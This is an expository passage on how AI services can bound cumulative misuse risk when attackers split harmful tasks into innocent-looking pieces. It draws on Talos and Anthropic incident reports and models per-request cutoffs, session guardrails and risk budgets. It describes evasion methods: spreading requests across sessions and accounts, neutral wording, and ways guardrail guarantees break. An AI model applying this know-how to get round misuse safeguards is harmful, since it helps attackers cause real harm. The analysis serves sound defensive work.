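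All of this assumes that ordinary users also ask for the pieces. Sun and colleagues had models rewrite the split-up requests for innocent settings, and kept a rewritten request only if its answer passed the same tests as the original. This shows that the same piece can serve an innocent purpose, but not how many real users want it. If hardly anyone else asks for a particular piece, the service can refuse it without turning away many innocent users, and a per-request cutoff may be enough.

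### Evidence from attackers

Attackers split tasks in practice. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, collected prompt logs that attackers had left on machines running AI coding assistants. In August 2026 it reported that some of the attackers had spread risky work across several sessions and files, and that this was effective against the models' protections.

Splitting was one of five tactics that Talos described. Unverified claims to own the targeted systems were among the most common, but Talos gave no counts for any tactic. The title of Mascellino (2026), *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, makes splitting look more dominant than the published evidence can establish.

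The clearest example in the Talos findings is Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran network intrusions without human supervision. Its operators divided each campaign among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which was given the full objective. Talos found little or no sign of refusals, and the operators broke into several organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia. However, the operators also described the work in neutral language, so some requests may have passed only because of their wording, and a better classifier could have caught those.

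Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One Iranian operator used free accounts across 16 organisations to develop surveillance tools and broke the projects into individually benign web-development requests. Claude refused nine out of ten of the operator's openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less consistent when the operator split the work across later, smaller sessions, though Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the split-up requests.

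A group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons also divided its work among sessions so that no single session revealed the full purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, which apparently failed, and came back to Claude within hours to find out why.

In a third case, a procurement manager in Russia used Claude to obtain goods for government and defence customers despite European trade controls. Anthropic calls the requests "individually mundane", since they concerned price quotes, tender documents and suppliers. But the manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described the aim of evading the controls. A safeguard would have had strong evidence of that aim if it had looked at all the manager's requests together, but almost none if it had looked at a single price quote.

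None of the three cases clearly meets all the conditions set by Sun and colleagues. Anthropic does not say whether the procurement manager asked for the whole task and was refused, or whether the Iranian operator could have built the tools without Claude.

The evidence also can't show how common decomposition is. Talos saw only attackers who carelessly left logs where its researchers could find them. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones, which may make splitting look more common than it is. The difficulty of detection probably makes it look less common, because investigators can recognise a split task only if they connect its pieces, so they are most likely to miss attackers who keep their requests well apart. Estimating a rate would require the number of split tasks and of all misuse attempts, and nobody has published either.

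The Anthropic cases also provide little evidence of how well splitting up tasks works against the stricter safeguards on Fable and Mythos. Except for one case of copying a model's abilities, they involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

### How much help the pieces give

A sceptic can reply that anyone able to split up and reassemble a harmful task probably needs little help. Glukhov and colleagues partly concede this. Their attack requires the user to know the structure $S$ and which requests will produce the right parts. In the extreme case, a user could ask for the letters of the alphabet and arrange them into a forbidden text, but they would need to have the text already, so they would learn nothing from the model.

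The field evidence partly supports the sceptic. Talos found that attackers' own skill largely determined what they achieved with AI. Novices built working tools with limited functions but couldn't improve them much. The people in Anthropic's weapons-development cases already had expertise with the hardware. If only experts can split a task well, splitting mostly helps the people who were already closest to succeeding.

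Under the definition, a task does not count as decomposed if the requester could complete it without the service. Jones and colleagues made a similar assumption earlier when they required their adversary to be "bounded". Otherwise, an adversary who could already produce the harmful output could ask a model to copy it, and the "misuse" would be meaningless. They argue that real adversaries are bounded at least when the work must run automatically, so that no human can step in at each stage, and when the models can do things that no human can.

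This reply settles what the word means, but it does not show that many real tasks fit the definition. The experiment by Sun and colleagues provides some cases in which the requester can plan a task but cannot carry it out. A small model that could not complete the tasks itself drew up the plans, and in 262 cases the answers to its requests were enough to complete the task. However, planning was easier than usual because each task came with a list of two to six required parts, and the model wrote one request for each. A real requester might have to discover the parts first. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that the user may be able to learn the task's structure from the service's model too, in which case the service would supply the plan as well as the answers.

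Help can also save time. The weapons group in Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers, with several copies writing, researching and reviewing code at once. Perhaps its members could have written the software themselves given enough months, so whether they meet the second condition depends on how long they are given to try. Sun and colleagues also had to set such a limit for their small model.

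It is therefore more useful to ask how much risk each answer adds than whether the requester needed the service at all. The added risk is $p - p_0$, the risk of answering minus the risk of refusing. Jones and colleagues relate their results to this difference, which they call *marginal risk*, and conclude that it could be large even for a model that never produces a harmful output. The difference is largest for a piece that the requester cannot get elsewhere, but the request alone usually does not show which piece that is.

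## How small risks add up

Even a service that knew the exact risk of every answer would still have to combine those risks to find the total. Ten requests that look equally safe could come from ten strangers, from one person asking the same thing ten times, or from one person collecting ten pieces of one task, and the total risk differs widely between these cases.

### Risks that stand alone

Suppose that every harm comes from a single answer and that the harms are independent, so that one harm makes another neither more nor less likely. If request $i$ has harm probability $p_i$, it causes no harm with probability $1-p_i$, and multiplying these gives the chance that $N$ requests cause no harm. Therefore

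$$P(\text{at least one harm}) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} (1 - p_i)$$

With a risk of 0.001 per request, the total grows as follows.

| Requests | Expected number of harms | Chance of at least one harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 693 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.99 |

When the individual risks are small, the formula is very close to $1 - e^{-S}$, where $S$ is the sum of the $p_i$. A million requests at one in a million therefore carry the same total risk as a thousand at one in a thousand. To keep the chance of any harm over ten million requests to 1%, a service would need an average risk of about one in a billion per request.

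A per-request cutoff does not determine the average expected harm per answer. With $C = 0.001$, ten million released answers could carry anything from almost no expected harm to 10,000 expected harms, depending on how far below the cutoff most requests fall.

Real requests are seldom independent, but the *union bound* holds anyway. If $A_i$ is the event that answer $i$ causes harm, then

$$P(A_1 \cup A_2 \cup \dots \cup A_N) \le \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

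This is because the average number of harms is the sum of the $p_i$, even if the events depend on one another. Whenever any harm occurs, the number of harms is at least 1, so the chance of at least one harm can't exceed the average number.

When risks are dependent, the total can be far below this bound. Suppose one person asks the same question 1,000 times and can do harm only with equipment that 1 person in 1,000 owns. Each answer has a risk of 0.001, and the total risk is also 0.001, because the person either has the equipment or doesn't. If instead exactly one of 1,000 users is certain to do harm, and nobody knows which, each answer again has a risk of 0.001, but the total is 1. The independent case, at 0.63, lies between the two.

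An operator who keeps the sum of the risks below a limit doesn't need to know how they are correlated, so the sum is a natural choice for a cumulative budget.

### Pieces that complete one another

The union bound holds for harms that a single answer causes by itself, but not for the harm from a split-up task, which requires several answers together. Let $F(S)$ be the probability of harm when a requester holds the set of answers $S$. If someone attempting the four-piece task would succeed half the time with all the pieces, $F$ is 0.5 for $\{A, B, C, D\}$ and 0 for every set that lacks a piece. The four answers' separate scores therefore add up to 0, although the full set carries a risk of 0.5.

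Adding up risk scores given to each answer separately understates the total risk when the answers complete one another, but overstates it when they repeat one another. Someone who gets the same dangerous answer twice is no more dangerous than after the first time, yet the sum counts the risk twice.

Scoring each answer by what it adds to the answers the requester already has corrects both errors. The added risks are

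$$F(\{A\}) - F(\varnothing), \quad F(\{A,B\}) - F(\{A\}), \quad \dots$$

and they always sum to the difference between $F$ of the full set and $F(\varnothing)$. In the example they are 0, 0, 0 and 0.5. If the requester asks for the pieces in reverse order, A adds the 0.5 and D adds nothing. The total is the same in any order, but no piece has a fixed risk of its own that a classifier could learn.

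The product formula also works when the risks are not independent, if each term depends on what came before. Let $h_i$ be the probability that answer $i$ causes the harm, given everything that came before and no harm so far. The chance of harm is then exactly $1 - \prod (1-h_i)$. To use this formula, a guardrail has to estimate the risk of each answer based on the earlier requests.

### What a history-aware cutoff guarantees

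Let $H = 1$ mean that a session would lead to harm if the guardrail never intervened. When request $t$ arrives, and before the service answers it, the guardrail calculates

$$M_t = P(H = 1 \mid \text{the session up to and including request } t)$$

and it stops the session the first time that $M_t \ge c$. The small $c$ is a limit on the whole session's probability of harm, whereas $C$ limits the risk of one answer. $M_0$ is the probability before the first request, which is the base rate among sessions.

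If the probabilities are correct, $M_t$ is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value:

$$E[M_{t+1} \mid \text{the session so far}] = M_t$$

For example, suppose a session has $M_t = 0.001$ and the next request has a 1% chance of raising this estimate to 0.05. In the other 99% of cases, the estimate has to fall to about 0.0005 to keep the average at 0.001. If the guardrail could predict that its estimate would rise on average, it should have raised the estimate already.

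To apply the rule to the four-piece task, suppose again that 1 in 100,000 people who ask for A is a splitter, and that half of the splitters succeed if nobody stops them. Suppose also that splitters always ask for the next piece in the same session, while only 1 in 30 of the remaining ordinary users does so at each step. Each further piece then multiplies the odds that the user is a splitter by 30.

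| Latest request | Chance that the user is a splitter | $M_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00001 | 0.000005 |
| B | 0.0003 | 0.00015 |
| C | 0.009 | 0.0045 |
| D | 0.21 | 0.11 |

With $c = 0.01$, the guardrail releases the first three pieces and stops at D. Of 100,000 people who ask for A, it stops the one splitter and, on average, about four ordinary users.

Two guarantees hold whatever the harmful task looks like. The first is that among sessions the guardrail never stops, fewer than a fraction $c$ of those with any given history lead to harm, because their $M_t$ was below $c$ at every request, including the last. This is weaker than it sounds, because it holds even if the guardrail never stops anyone. That happens when the history reveals nothing, so $M_t$ stays at the base rate, which is below $c$. The rule does ensure that no group of sessions the guardrail can identify as having a risk of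 $c$ or more gets through.

The other guarantee limits how often the guardrail intervenes. Let $q$ be the share of sessions that it stops, and freeze $M_t$ in each of them at the moment of the stop. By the martingale property, the average of the final values over all sessions is still $M_0$. The stopped sessions contribute at least $qc$ to that average and the others contribute at least zero, so

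$$qc \le M_0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q \le \frac{M_0}{c}$$

With $M_0 = 0.00001$ and $c = 0.01$, the guardrail stops at most 0.1% of sessions, however long they run. In ten million sessions, that is at most 10,000 stops on average. At least 1% of the stopped sessions would have led to harm, so there are at most 99 needless stops for each useful one. By comparison, the detector in the first example produced 1,100 false alarms for each true one.

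This is Ville's inequality again, which Bengio and colleagues explain with a share price. If a share's expected price never rises, nobody can profit on average by buying it and waiting for it to reach some multiple of what they paid. A rise from 0.00001 to 0.01 multiplies the price by 1,000, so the chance of it happening is at most 1 in 1,000.

### Where the guarantees break

Both guarantees require calibrated probabilities. If the true probability of harm is ten times the estimate, sessions with a risk of almost 0.1 get past a limit of 0.01. If the estimate is ten times the true probability, the guardrail may stop up to 1% of sessions instead of 0.1%. Estimates that start out correct can also become wrong, because $M_0$ rises when more attackers arrive and the same history indicates a different probability of harm when attackers change their habits.

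A guardrail that scores each request separately can stop many harmless sessions over time, even if its scores are calibrated. Suppose a stateless guardrail perfectly estimates the chance that a session is harmful given only the current request. On any one request, at most 0.1% of sessions can reach the limit. But a different 0.1% may reach it on the next request, so over 50 requests the guardrail could stop nearly 5% of sessions, almost all of them harmless. The martingale bound doesn't grow with the number of requests because each new estimate uses all the evidence from earlier requests, both reassuring and alarming.

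Stopping must also prevent the harm. In the crossword example, a reader with three of the four answers might guess the last one, in which case refusing the fourth clue comes too late. An agent may have done the damage several actions before its history looks suspicious. A user stopped by the guardrail can also open a new session, where the estimate starts again at $M_0$ unless the service carries over the old history.

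The harm also has to belong to one session. If the splitter in the table requests D from a second account, the first session ends at 0.0045, below the limit, and the second starts near the base rate.

Even when every assumption holds, the limit applies to one session at a time. If 100 independent sessions each end at 0.009, the chance that at least one leads to harm is

$$1 - (1 - 0.009)^{100} \approx 0.60$$

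A session is a larger unit than a request, but risk still adds up across sessions, just as it added up to give the bandit a 0.93 chance of death. Over ten million sessions, the limit of 0.01 alone would allow almost 100,000 harms. The base rate of 0.00001 implies only about 100 harms even with no guardrail, so the limit is not a useful bound on the total at that scale.

### Risks too small to count

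Risk analysts and philosophers have met a more general version of this difficulty in *de minimis* principles, which let a decision-maker ignore a risk, or treat it very differently from others, if it is small enough. In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue that no such threshold belongs in a theory of how people should choose, whether the threshold is a probability or an expected loss.

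They first consider the size of the group. Some writers have regarded a 1-in-a-trillion lifetime risk of death as plainly negligible. In a world of $10^{20}$ people, though, exposing everyone to that risk would cause about a hundred million expected deaths. A risk of 1 in 10,000 is far larger, but in a population of 100 it would probably kill nobody. A defender of the principle can accept this and let the threshold depend on the context.

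But someone then has to choose the context, and Lundgren and Stefánsson see a dilemma in that choice. Consider a chemical that gives each person a 1 in 10 million chance of death (the figures are invented). In a town of 1,000 people, the chance that it kills anyone is 1 in 10,000, which the town council may regard as negligible. If 50,000 such towns do the same, the chemical reaches 50 million people, and the chance of at least one death is over 99%. The principle, applied to each town separately, therefore permits people to ignore a nearly certain death.

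Judging the risk globally avoids this result but requires far more information. A regulator would have to consider everyone the chemical will ever affect and the other chemicals that later decisions will introduce. People with limited time and knowledge can't do that, and saving them such work was one of the principle's main attractions. If decision-makers may choose either level, they can reach contradictory verdicts on the same risk.

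An operator who allows each request because its individual risk is tiny is in the same position as the town council. Yet a per-request cutoff need not be a *de minimis* principle. Lundgren and Stefánsson distinguish ignoring a risk from accepting it. For example, a patient may accept a high risk of side effects because the medicine is worth it. An operator who derives $C$ from the benefit and the possible harm accepts the risk in this sense. The local-or-global problem returns if the operator treats the accepted risk as zero in later decisions.

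Another objection concerns risks that can be avoided without giving anything up. Suppose two playground paints are identical, except that one slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a rare condition. If the committee may ignore that risk completely, the paints count as equally good, even though the safer one is at least as good in every possible case and better in one. This violates *statewise dominance*, the rule that such an option should be preferred. Lundgren and Stefánsson direct this objection only at versions of the principle that ignore tiny risks completely, since versions that use them to break ties avoid this particular problem.

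Defenders of the principle have tried other ways of drawing the line. Aven and Seif defended it as useful in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) replied to them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*. According to the 2020 paper, a threshold that also depends on how much one knows about the risk does not remove the dilemma, because the problem recurs at every level of certainty at which the principle applies. Martin Smith proposes sorting risks by how abnormal an event would be instead of how improbable. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) give three arguments against that theory in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, and Smith answers them and suggests modifications in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. The dispute is still open, but sorting by abnormality would be little help to a guardrail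 against split-up tasks, because the pieces look entirely normal.

### How to count acts and outcomes

Decision theorists have a different reason for ignoring small probabilities. Someone who maximises expected value can end up paying a stranger who promises an enormous reward, since a big enough reward outweighs any doubt about the promise. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake.

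*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) lists several proposed thresholds for a very small probability. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that chance. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 on similar grounds. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance that a fair coin lands tails 50 times in a row.

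Accumulation is hardly a practical problem at Monton's threshold, because a trillion requests at that level would carry a total risk of about 1 in 2,000. But a guardrail that blocked everything riskier would refuse almost every request on a sensitive subject. Buffon's threshold is closer to what a usable guardrail needs, and at that level the total risk passes one half after about 7,000 independent requests.

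Isaacs objected in 2016 that someone who ignores small probabilities can end up taking a large risk over a series of choices. Suppose each press of a button pays one dollar and has a 1 in a million chance of killing someone. A person who ignores risks below a threshold of 1 in 100,000 will press it. The same reasoning applies to every later press, and after a million presses there is a 63% chance that someone has died. Monton and the philosopher Nicholas Smith reply that one should judge relevantly similar choices together, and ignore the danger only if the total probability stays below the threshold.

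This reply works well for the button, because every press is alike, but it is harder to apply to a split-up task. The requests for A, B, C and D belong together, but they may concern four different subjects, so their wording doesn't show that they are relevantly similar. The matched benign requests for A do resemble the splitter's request for A, but they come from other people with other purposes, so grouping by similarity would put the wrong requests in the same total.

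Kosonen finds another limit to the reply. Combining several gambles into one can push the probability of each outcome below the threshold, so that a person values the combination differently from its parts. A trader could exploit this to make them pay for something they could have kept for free, and judging similar choices together does not prevent it.

Outcomes raise the same counting problem as acts, because every outcome is improbable if described in enough detail. The chance that a dart hits any exact point on a board may be zero, but it would be foolish to ignore every point where it could land. Kosonen applies this to an AI-driven catastrophe, which could happen in so many ways that each might fall below the threshold even if the catastrophe as a whole is likely. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) likewise describes lotteries in which every outcome has a small probability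 and none should be ignored, so anyone who ignores small probabilities needs a procedure for recognising such lotteries.

The obvious fix is to group outcomes that are equally good or bad. Kosonen tests one version of this with two space programmes and a threshold just above 2%. Humanity's lifespan, in billions of years, depends on the following events.

| Probability of the event | Lifespan with programme 1 | Lifespan with programme 2 |
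|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2 | 2 |
| 1% | 5 | 2 |
| 1% | 5 | 5 |
| 95% | 1 | 1 |

Programme 1 is at least as good as programme 2 in every event and better in one. But comparing each programme with doing nothing and grouping its equal results gives programme 1 a 2% chance of 5 billion years and programme 2 a 1% chance. Both chances fall below the threshold, and ignoring them leaves programme 1 with an expected lifespan of 1.03 billion years and programme 2 with 1.04 billion, before subtracting a small loss that is the same for both. The worse programme comes out ahead under this rule because the grouping removes two good events from programme 1 and only one from programme 2.

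When many people are involved, adding up risks requires deciding whose acts to count. In Kosonen's example of celebratory gunfire, someone shoots into the air above a crowd. Each person enjoys brief excitement and has a negligible chance of being hit, but the bullet will very probably hit someone. In another example, many defence systems each have a tiny chance of deflecting an asteroid. If every operator ignores that chance to avoid a small sacrifice, the asteroid strikes, even though the systems together would almost certainly have deflected it.

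One solution is to ask whether the group as a whole has more than a negligible chance of making a difference. Kosonen points out that what one person ought to do then depends on the choices of strangers, perhaps very distant ones, and that nobody knows how many such choices there are. Counting fewer people makes the calculation easier, but the original problem then returns between those inside the group and those outside it. A service faces the same trade-off when it chooses a unit of account for adding up risk.

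One can also do without a threshold for negligible risks. Mintz-Woo (2016), in *A New Defence of Probability Discounting*, uses "discounting" to mean multiplying each outcome's value by its probability, so even very small risks count a little. He discusses driving, which kills tens of thousands of people a year in the United States, although a single trip adds almost nothing to the danger. If one judges only the practice as a whole, one misses the difference between trips that add a minute risk and trips that add a substantial one. Weighing each trip's small risk against its small benefit preserves that difference.

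The best defence of the per-request cutoff against the charge that risks add up is that benefits add up too. If a harm is 999 times as bad as a harmless answer is good, 1,000 answers with a risk of 0.0005 each bring an expected benefit of 999.5 units and an expected loss of 499.5. Releasing all the answers is therefore worthwhile, even though the chance of at least one harm is about 39%. Splitting a separate risk into smaller parts doesn't change the total expected loss, so comparing expected benefit with expected loss is much harder to get around than a threshold.

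The defence has two gaps. It needs the right probability of harm for each answer, but a piece of a split-up task has a probability of zero when judged alone. It also assumes that enough small benefits can compensate for a large loss. An operator who would not accept more than a 1% chance of a catastrophe over a year, however useful the service was, needs a limit on total risk.

### Cash deposits

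US banking law shows how a threshold can work even though people can split up what it measures. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its regulations, a bank must report cash transactions above a limit that has long been $10,000. The bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that the total cash paid in, or the total taken out, exceeds the limit in one business day. A customer who deposits $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 in the afternoon therefore triggers a report.

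Someone could still deposit $9,000 on each of three days. Since 1986, a separate provision has made it a crime to break up transactions to avoid the report. This crime, called *structuring*, can extend over several days and banks, and it applies even if the money came from a legal source. A shop that deposits $9,000 a day because that is what it earns commits no crime.

The law thus resolves the local-or-global dilemma by using a total that a bank can manage, one person's cash in one day, and by banning structuring, which means splitting up cash to get around that total. An AI service could copy the daily total fairly easily. The ban on structuring is harder to copy because it depends on the person's purpose, which investigators can examine for weeks but a guardrail has to infer before the AI answers.

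Deposits are also easier to add up than risks. Dollars add up exactly, in any order, but the risk of one piece of a task depends on which other pieces the requester has. A needless report creates paperwork for the bank but doesn't stop the deposit, whereas wrongly blocking an AI request leaves the user without an answer. Even so, if two people each deposit $6,000 for the same owner, the bank has to combine the deposits in its daily total only if it knows that both are acting for that owner.

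## Cumulative risk budgets

Under a cumulative risk budget, the guardrail keeps a running total of the estimated risk of the answers it has released, and refuses any answer that would take the total above a cap. From here on, $B$ stands for this cap and $b$ for the benefit of a harmless answer. When request $t$ arrives, the guardrail estimates a probability of harm $r_t$, the *charge*, and releases the answer only if

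$$r_t + \sum_{\text{released } s < t} r_s \le B$$

With $B = 0.05$ and 0.0496 already used, the guardrail would release an answer with a charge of 0.0003 but refuse one with a charge of 0.001. After the first refusal, it can end the session or keep answering requests whose charges still fit, and the total stays within $B$ either way.

If every answer carries a risk of 0.0009, this budget runs out after 55 answers, whereas a per-request cutoff of 0.001 would allow any number.

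### What a budget guarantees

Let $h_t$ be the true probability that releasing answer $t$ causes harm, given the request and everything that came before it. If a harm needs several answers, count it as caused by the answer that completes the set. Suppose also that no charge is too low, so $r_t \ge h_t$ for every answer. By the union bound, the chance of any harm is at most the expected number of harms, and therefore

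$$P(\text{any harm}) \le E\Bigl[\sum_{\text{released } t} h_t\Bigr] \le E\Bigl[\sum_{\text{released } t} r_t\Bigr] \le B$$

The risks need not be independent, and nobody has to fix the number of requests in advance. The requester can choose each request after reading the previous answer, because the guardrail sets the charge after it receives the request and before it releases anything.

The condition $r_t \ge h_t$ is hard to meet because $h_t$ depends on the history. If the guardrail scores each piece of the four-piece task separately, every piece gets a risk of zero, and the user can complete the task without using any of the budget. If it assigns D a risk of 0.11, the chance of harm that the earlier session had reached by that point, it refuses D under a budget of 0.05.

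### Risk allocation in control engineering

Control engineers budget risk in this way when they plan the movements of vehicles whose position is uncertain. They often face a *joint chance constraint*, which requires many conditions to hold together with at least a given probability. For example, a drone may have to stay clear of every obstacle throughout its flight with a probability of 99.9%. The exact joint probability is usually too hard to calculate, so in 2008 Ono and Williams proposed *risk allocation*, which divides the permitted risk $\Delta$ among the individual conditions. If condition $i$ fails with probability at most $\delta_i$, then

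$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \delta_i \le \Delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(\text{any condition fails}) \le \Delta$$

*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) illustrates the method with a racing car that must finish as fast as possible with less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. The planner converts each $\delta_i$ into a safety margin between the car and the wall, with a smaller $\delta_i$ giving a wider margin. A good driver leaves a narrow margin at the corner, where driving close to the wall saves time, and a wide one on the straights, where it doesn't.

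Suppose the track has one corner and nine straights, and the car's position error follows a normal distribution. An even split gives each part of the track a risk of 0.01% and a margin of 3.7 standard deviations. The planner could instead give the corner 0.091% and each straight 0.001%. The total is still 0.1%, but the margin at the corner shrinks to 3.1 standard deviations while the margin on each straight grows to 4.3.

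How much the sum overstates the risk depends on how the failures are related. The true failure probability can equal $\Delta$ if no two conditions can fail together, but it can be as low as $\Delta/N$ if they always fail together. Ono and colleagues expect most practical problems to be closer to the first case, and with independent failures and $\Delta = 1\%$ the true probability is still above 0.99%. An even split can leave much more of the allowed risk unused. In an experiment in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020), the true risk was far below the allocated risk under an even split, but followed it closely once the researchers optimised the allocation. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) still uses this method, requiring the individual limits to add up to no more than the overall limit.

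Engineers can also set a separate limit for each kind of failure. In one example from Ono and colleagues, a small aircraft is allowed at most a 1% chance of failing to keep to its itinerary, but at most a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. An AI service could likewise have a tiny budget for catastrophic harms and a larger one for minor harms.

The racing car also suggests how a service should spend its budget. If it knew all its requests in advance and their risks were separate, it would get the most benefit by releasing the answers with the highest ratio of benefit to risk until the budget ran out. That amounts to choosing a price of risk $\lambda$ and releasing answer $t$ when

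$$r_t < \frac{b_t}{\lambda}$$

This is a per-request cutoff, almost the same as the earlier formula for $C$ but with $\lambda$ in place of the loss from a harm. If the budget is tight, $\lambda$ is larger than that loss, and the service refuses some answers that would be worth releasing if it compared only benefit and loss. So when risks are separate and traffic is predictable, the budget determines how strict the cutoff must be, and the two are not really alternatives. Unlike the driver, who knows the track, a service has to forecast next year's requests and adjust $\lambda$ as it goes.

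### Privacy budgets

Organisations that publish statistics about people have a similar problem with accumulation. One approximate answer about a database may reveal almost nothing about any individual, but thousands of answers together can reveal a great deal. *Differential privacy* limits this by adding random noise to the answers. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two databases that differ in one person's entry. A procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible answers,

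$$P(M(x) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(M(x') \in S) + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0$, one person's data can make any given answer at most about 1% more likely. For a question such as "how many people in the database have diabetes?", the organisation can achieve this by adding noise with an average size of 100 people.

*Composition theorems* give the total for several answers. Under basic composition, the $\varepsilon$ values and the $\delta$ values simply add up, so 1,000 answers with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ have a total of 10. Advanced composition gives a better bound for $k$ answers, in exchange for a small extra failure probability $\hat\delta$:

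$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1)k + \varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\hat\delta)}, \qquad \delta_{\text{total}} = k\delta + \hat\delta$$

With $\hat\delta$ at one in a million, the same 1,000 answers total about 1.8. The total is lower because some noisy answers are evidence for the true database and others are evidence against it, so their effects partly cancel.

This saving doesn't apply to a harm budget, because a harmless answer doesn't cancel a harmful one. The expected number of harms therefore grows in proportion to the number of answers.

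These theorems assume that the analyst fixes the number of questions and their $\varepsilon$ values in advance. In practice, analysts choose each question after seeing the last answer, and may continue until they find something interesting. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) therefore defines a *privacy filter*, a rule that takes the $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ of every question so far, including the one under consideration, and outputs "continue" or "halt". Whatever strategy the analyst follows, a valid filter ensures that the privacy loss exceeds the budget with probability at most $\delta_g$, which the operator chooses. The paper also defines an *odometer*, which gives an upper bound on the loss so far without a preset budget.

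Rogers and colleagues prove that a running sum is both a valid filter and a valid odometer. *DDUO* (2021), which describes privacy-tracking software, notes that choosing the parameters adaptively does not weaken the bound under basic composition. Under advanced composition, however, putting the values actually used into the formula does not necessarily give a valid bound. Rogers and colleagues construct a filter that comes close to the advanced bound, with somewhat worse constants.

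The harm budget is a filter of the summing kind, and it handles a requester who adapts to earlier answers for the same reason.

### Where the privacy analogy fails

The $\varepsilon$ of a privacy mechanism can be proven because the organisation adds the noise itself. The inequality holds for every database and every analyst, whatever else the analyst knows. The charge $r_t$, by contrast, is an estimate of what a stranger will do with an answer, which depends on the stranger's aims, skills, equipment and other sources of information. If the estimates are too low, the running total will be too low as well, and the error can't be detected from the total. Attackers also have a reason to look for requests that the guardrail scores too low.

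Differential privacy is preserved under *post-processing*, which means that no calculation on the released answers can increase the privacy loss. An analyst can combine a thousand answers, and the composition theorem still covers the result. But when a harmful task is split up, four answers that carry no risk alone can create a risk of 0.5 when combined. A harm budget covers that risk only if someone has already included it in the amounts deducted for the answers.

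Everyone who queries a database also shares its privacy budget. Rogers and colleagues mention that composition covers many loosely coordinated analysts querying the same data, so the organisation does not need to know which of them are working together. To provide the same protection, an AI service would have to count everyone's requests against a single budget.

### A limit for each query and a limit for the deployment

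*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* comes from a team led by Bengio, the scientific director of the nonprofit LawZero, and distinguishes clearly between the risk of one answer and the risk of all answers. For each query, the guardrail uses the predictor $Q$ to estimate the probability of a harmful event $H$ if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. With $c$ for the context, which can include earlier queries, it calculates the increase in log-odds

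$$\Delta_{\text{release}} = \Bigl[\operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{withhold})\Bigr]_+$$

where the plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero. The guardrail withholds the answer if the increase is at least $\alpha$ (unrelated to the $\alpha$ in the 2024 bound).

The other threshold, $A_{\text{safe}}$, applies to the whole deployment. It limits how much running the guarded system can raise the log-odds of $H$, compared with a system that withholds every answer. This time the probabilities are those an ideal Bayesian reasoner would reach from the same data, because the paper uses $A_{\text{safe}}$ to define which predictors are dangerous.

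Limiting each answer to $\alpha$ is not enough to keep the total risk low. Suppose the background probability of $H$ is one in a million and $\alpha = 0.01$, so that each answer may raise the odds by about 1%. If 1,000 answers each came close to that limit and the increases added up, the log-odds would rise by about 10. The odds would then be about 22,000 times as high, and the probability of $H$ would be about 2%. To keep the odds from more than doubling, an operator would set $A_{\text{safe}} = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Split evenly over 1,000 answers, that budget would allow each to raise the log-odds by only 0.00069.

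The paper acknowledges that many releases, each acceptable alone, could combine into a larger effect, and that a real deployment would have to establish how the two kinds of increase are related. For a deployment of limited length, it suggests dividing $A_{\text{safe}}$ among the releases, either evenly or through an "online risk budget". It does not design a cumulative budget, and leaves resets, running totals and changing values of $\alpha$ to future work.

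Its main theorem also addresses a different danger by bounding the chance that training produces a predictor whose guarded deployment would exceed $A_{\text{safe}}$. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way over many queries, which the authors expect to be very rare. In their illustration, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each, so the guardrail has to make 10,000 wrong approvals. Someone who splits up a harmful task needs no such mistakes, because the requests themselves are coordinated and each approval may be correct on the evidence available. The paper excludes deliberate human misuse from its scope. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also excludes it, along with one-off honest mistakes and the safety of larger agentic systems built on the predictor.

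### Budgets for a single agent run

Researchers have built and tested risk budgets for AI agents, each covering one run of a task. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) give all the steps of a run a shared budget of about 20 points on a risk scale. The points are not probabilities. Fixed rules score features of each step, such as the tool, its inputs and any sign of secret data, and a language model then adds its own risk score.

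Before the agent takes a step, the system samples several possible outcomes and calculates a harm score for each. It averages the worst 5% or so, giving the most weight to the most harmful, because an ordinary average would hide a rare disaster among many harmless outcomes. It then compares the result with the remaining budget. If the result is below the remaining budget, the agent takes the step. If the two are equal, the agent takes the step and then stops. If the result is higher, the system rejects the step, returns to the previous state and tries another action. After about three failed attempts, it gives a fixed safe response and ends the run.

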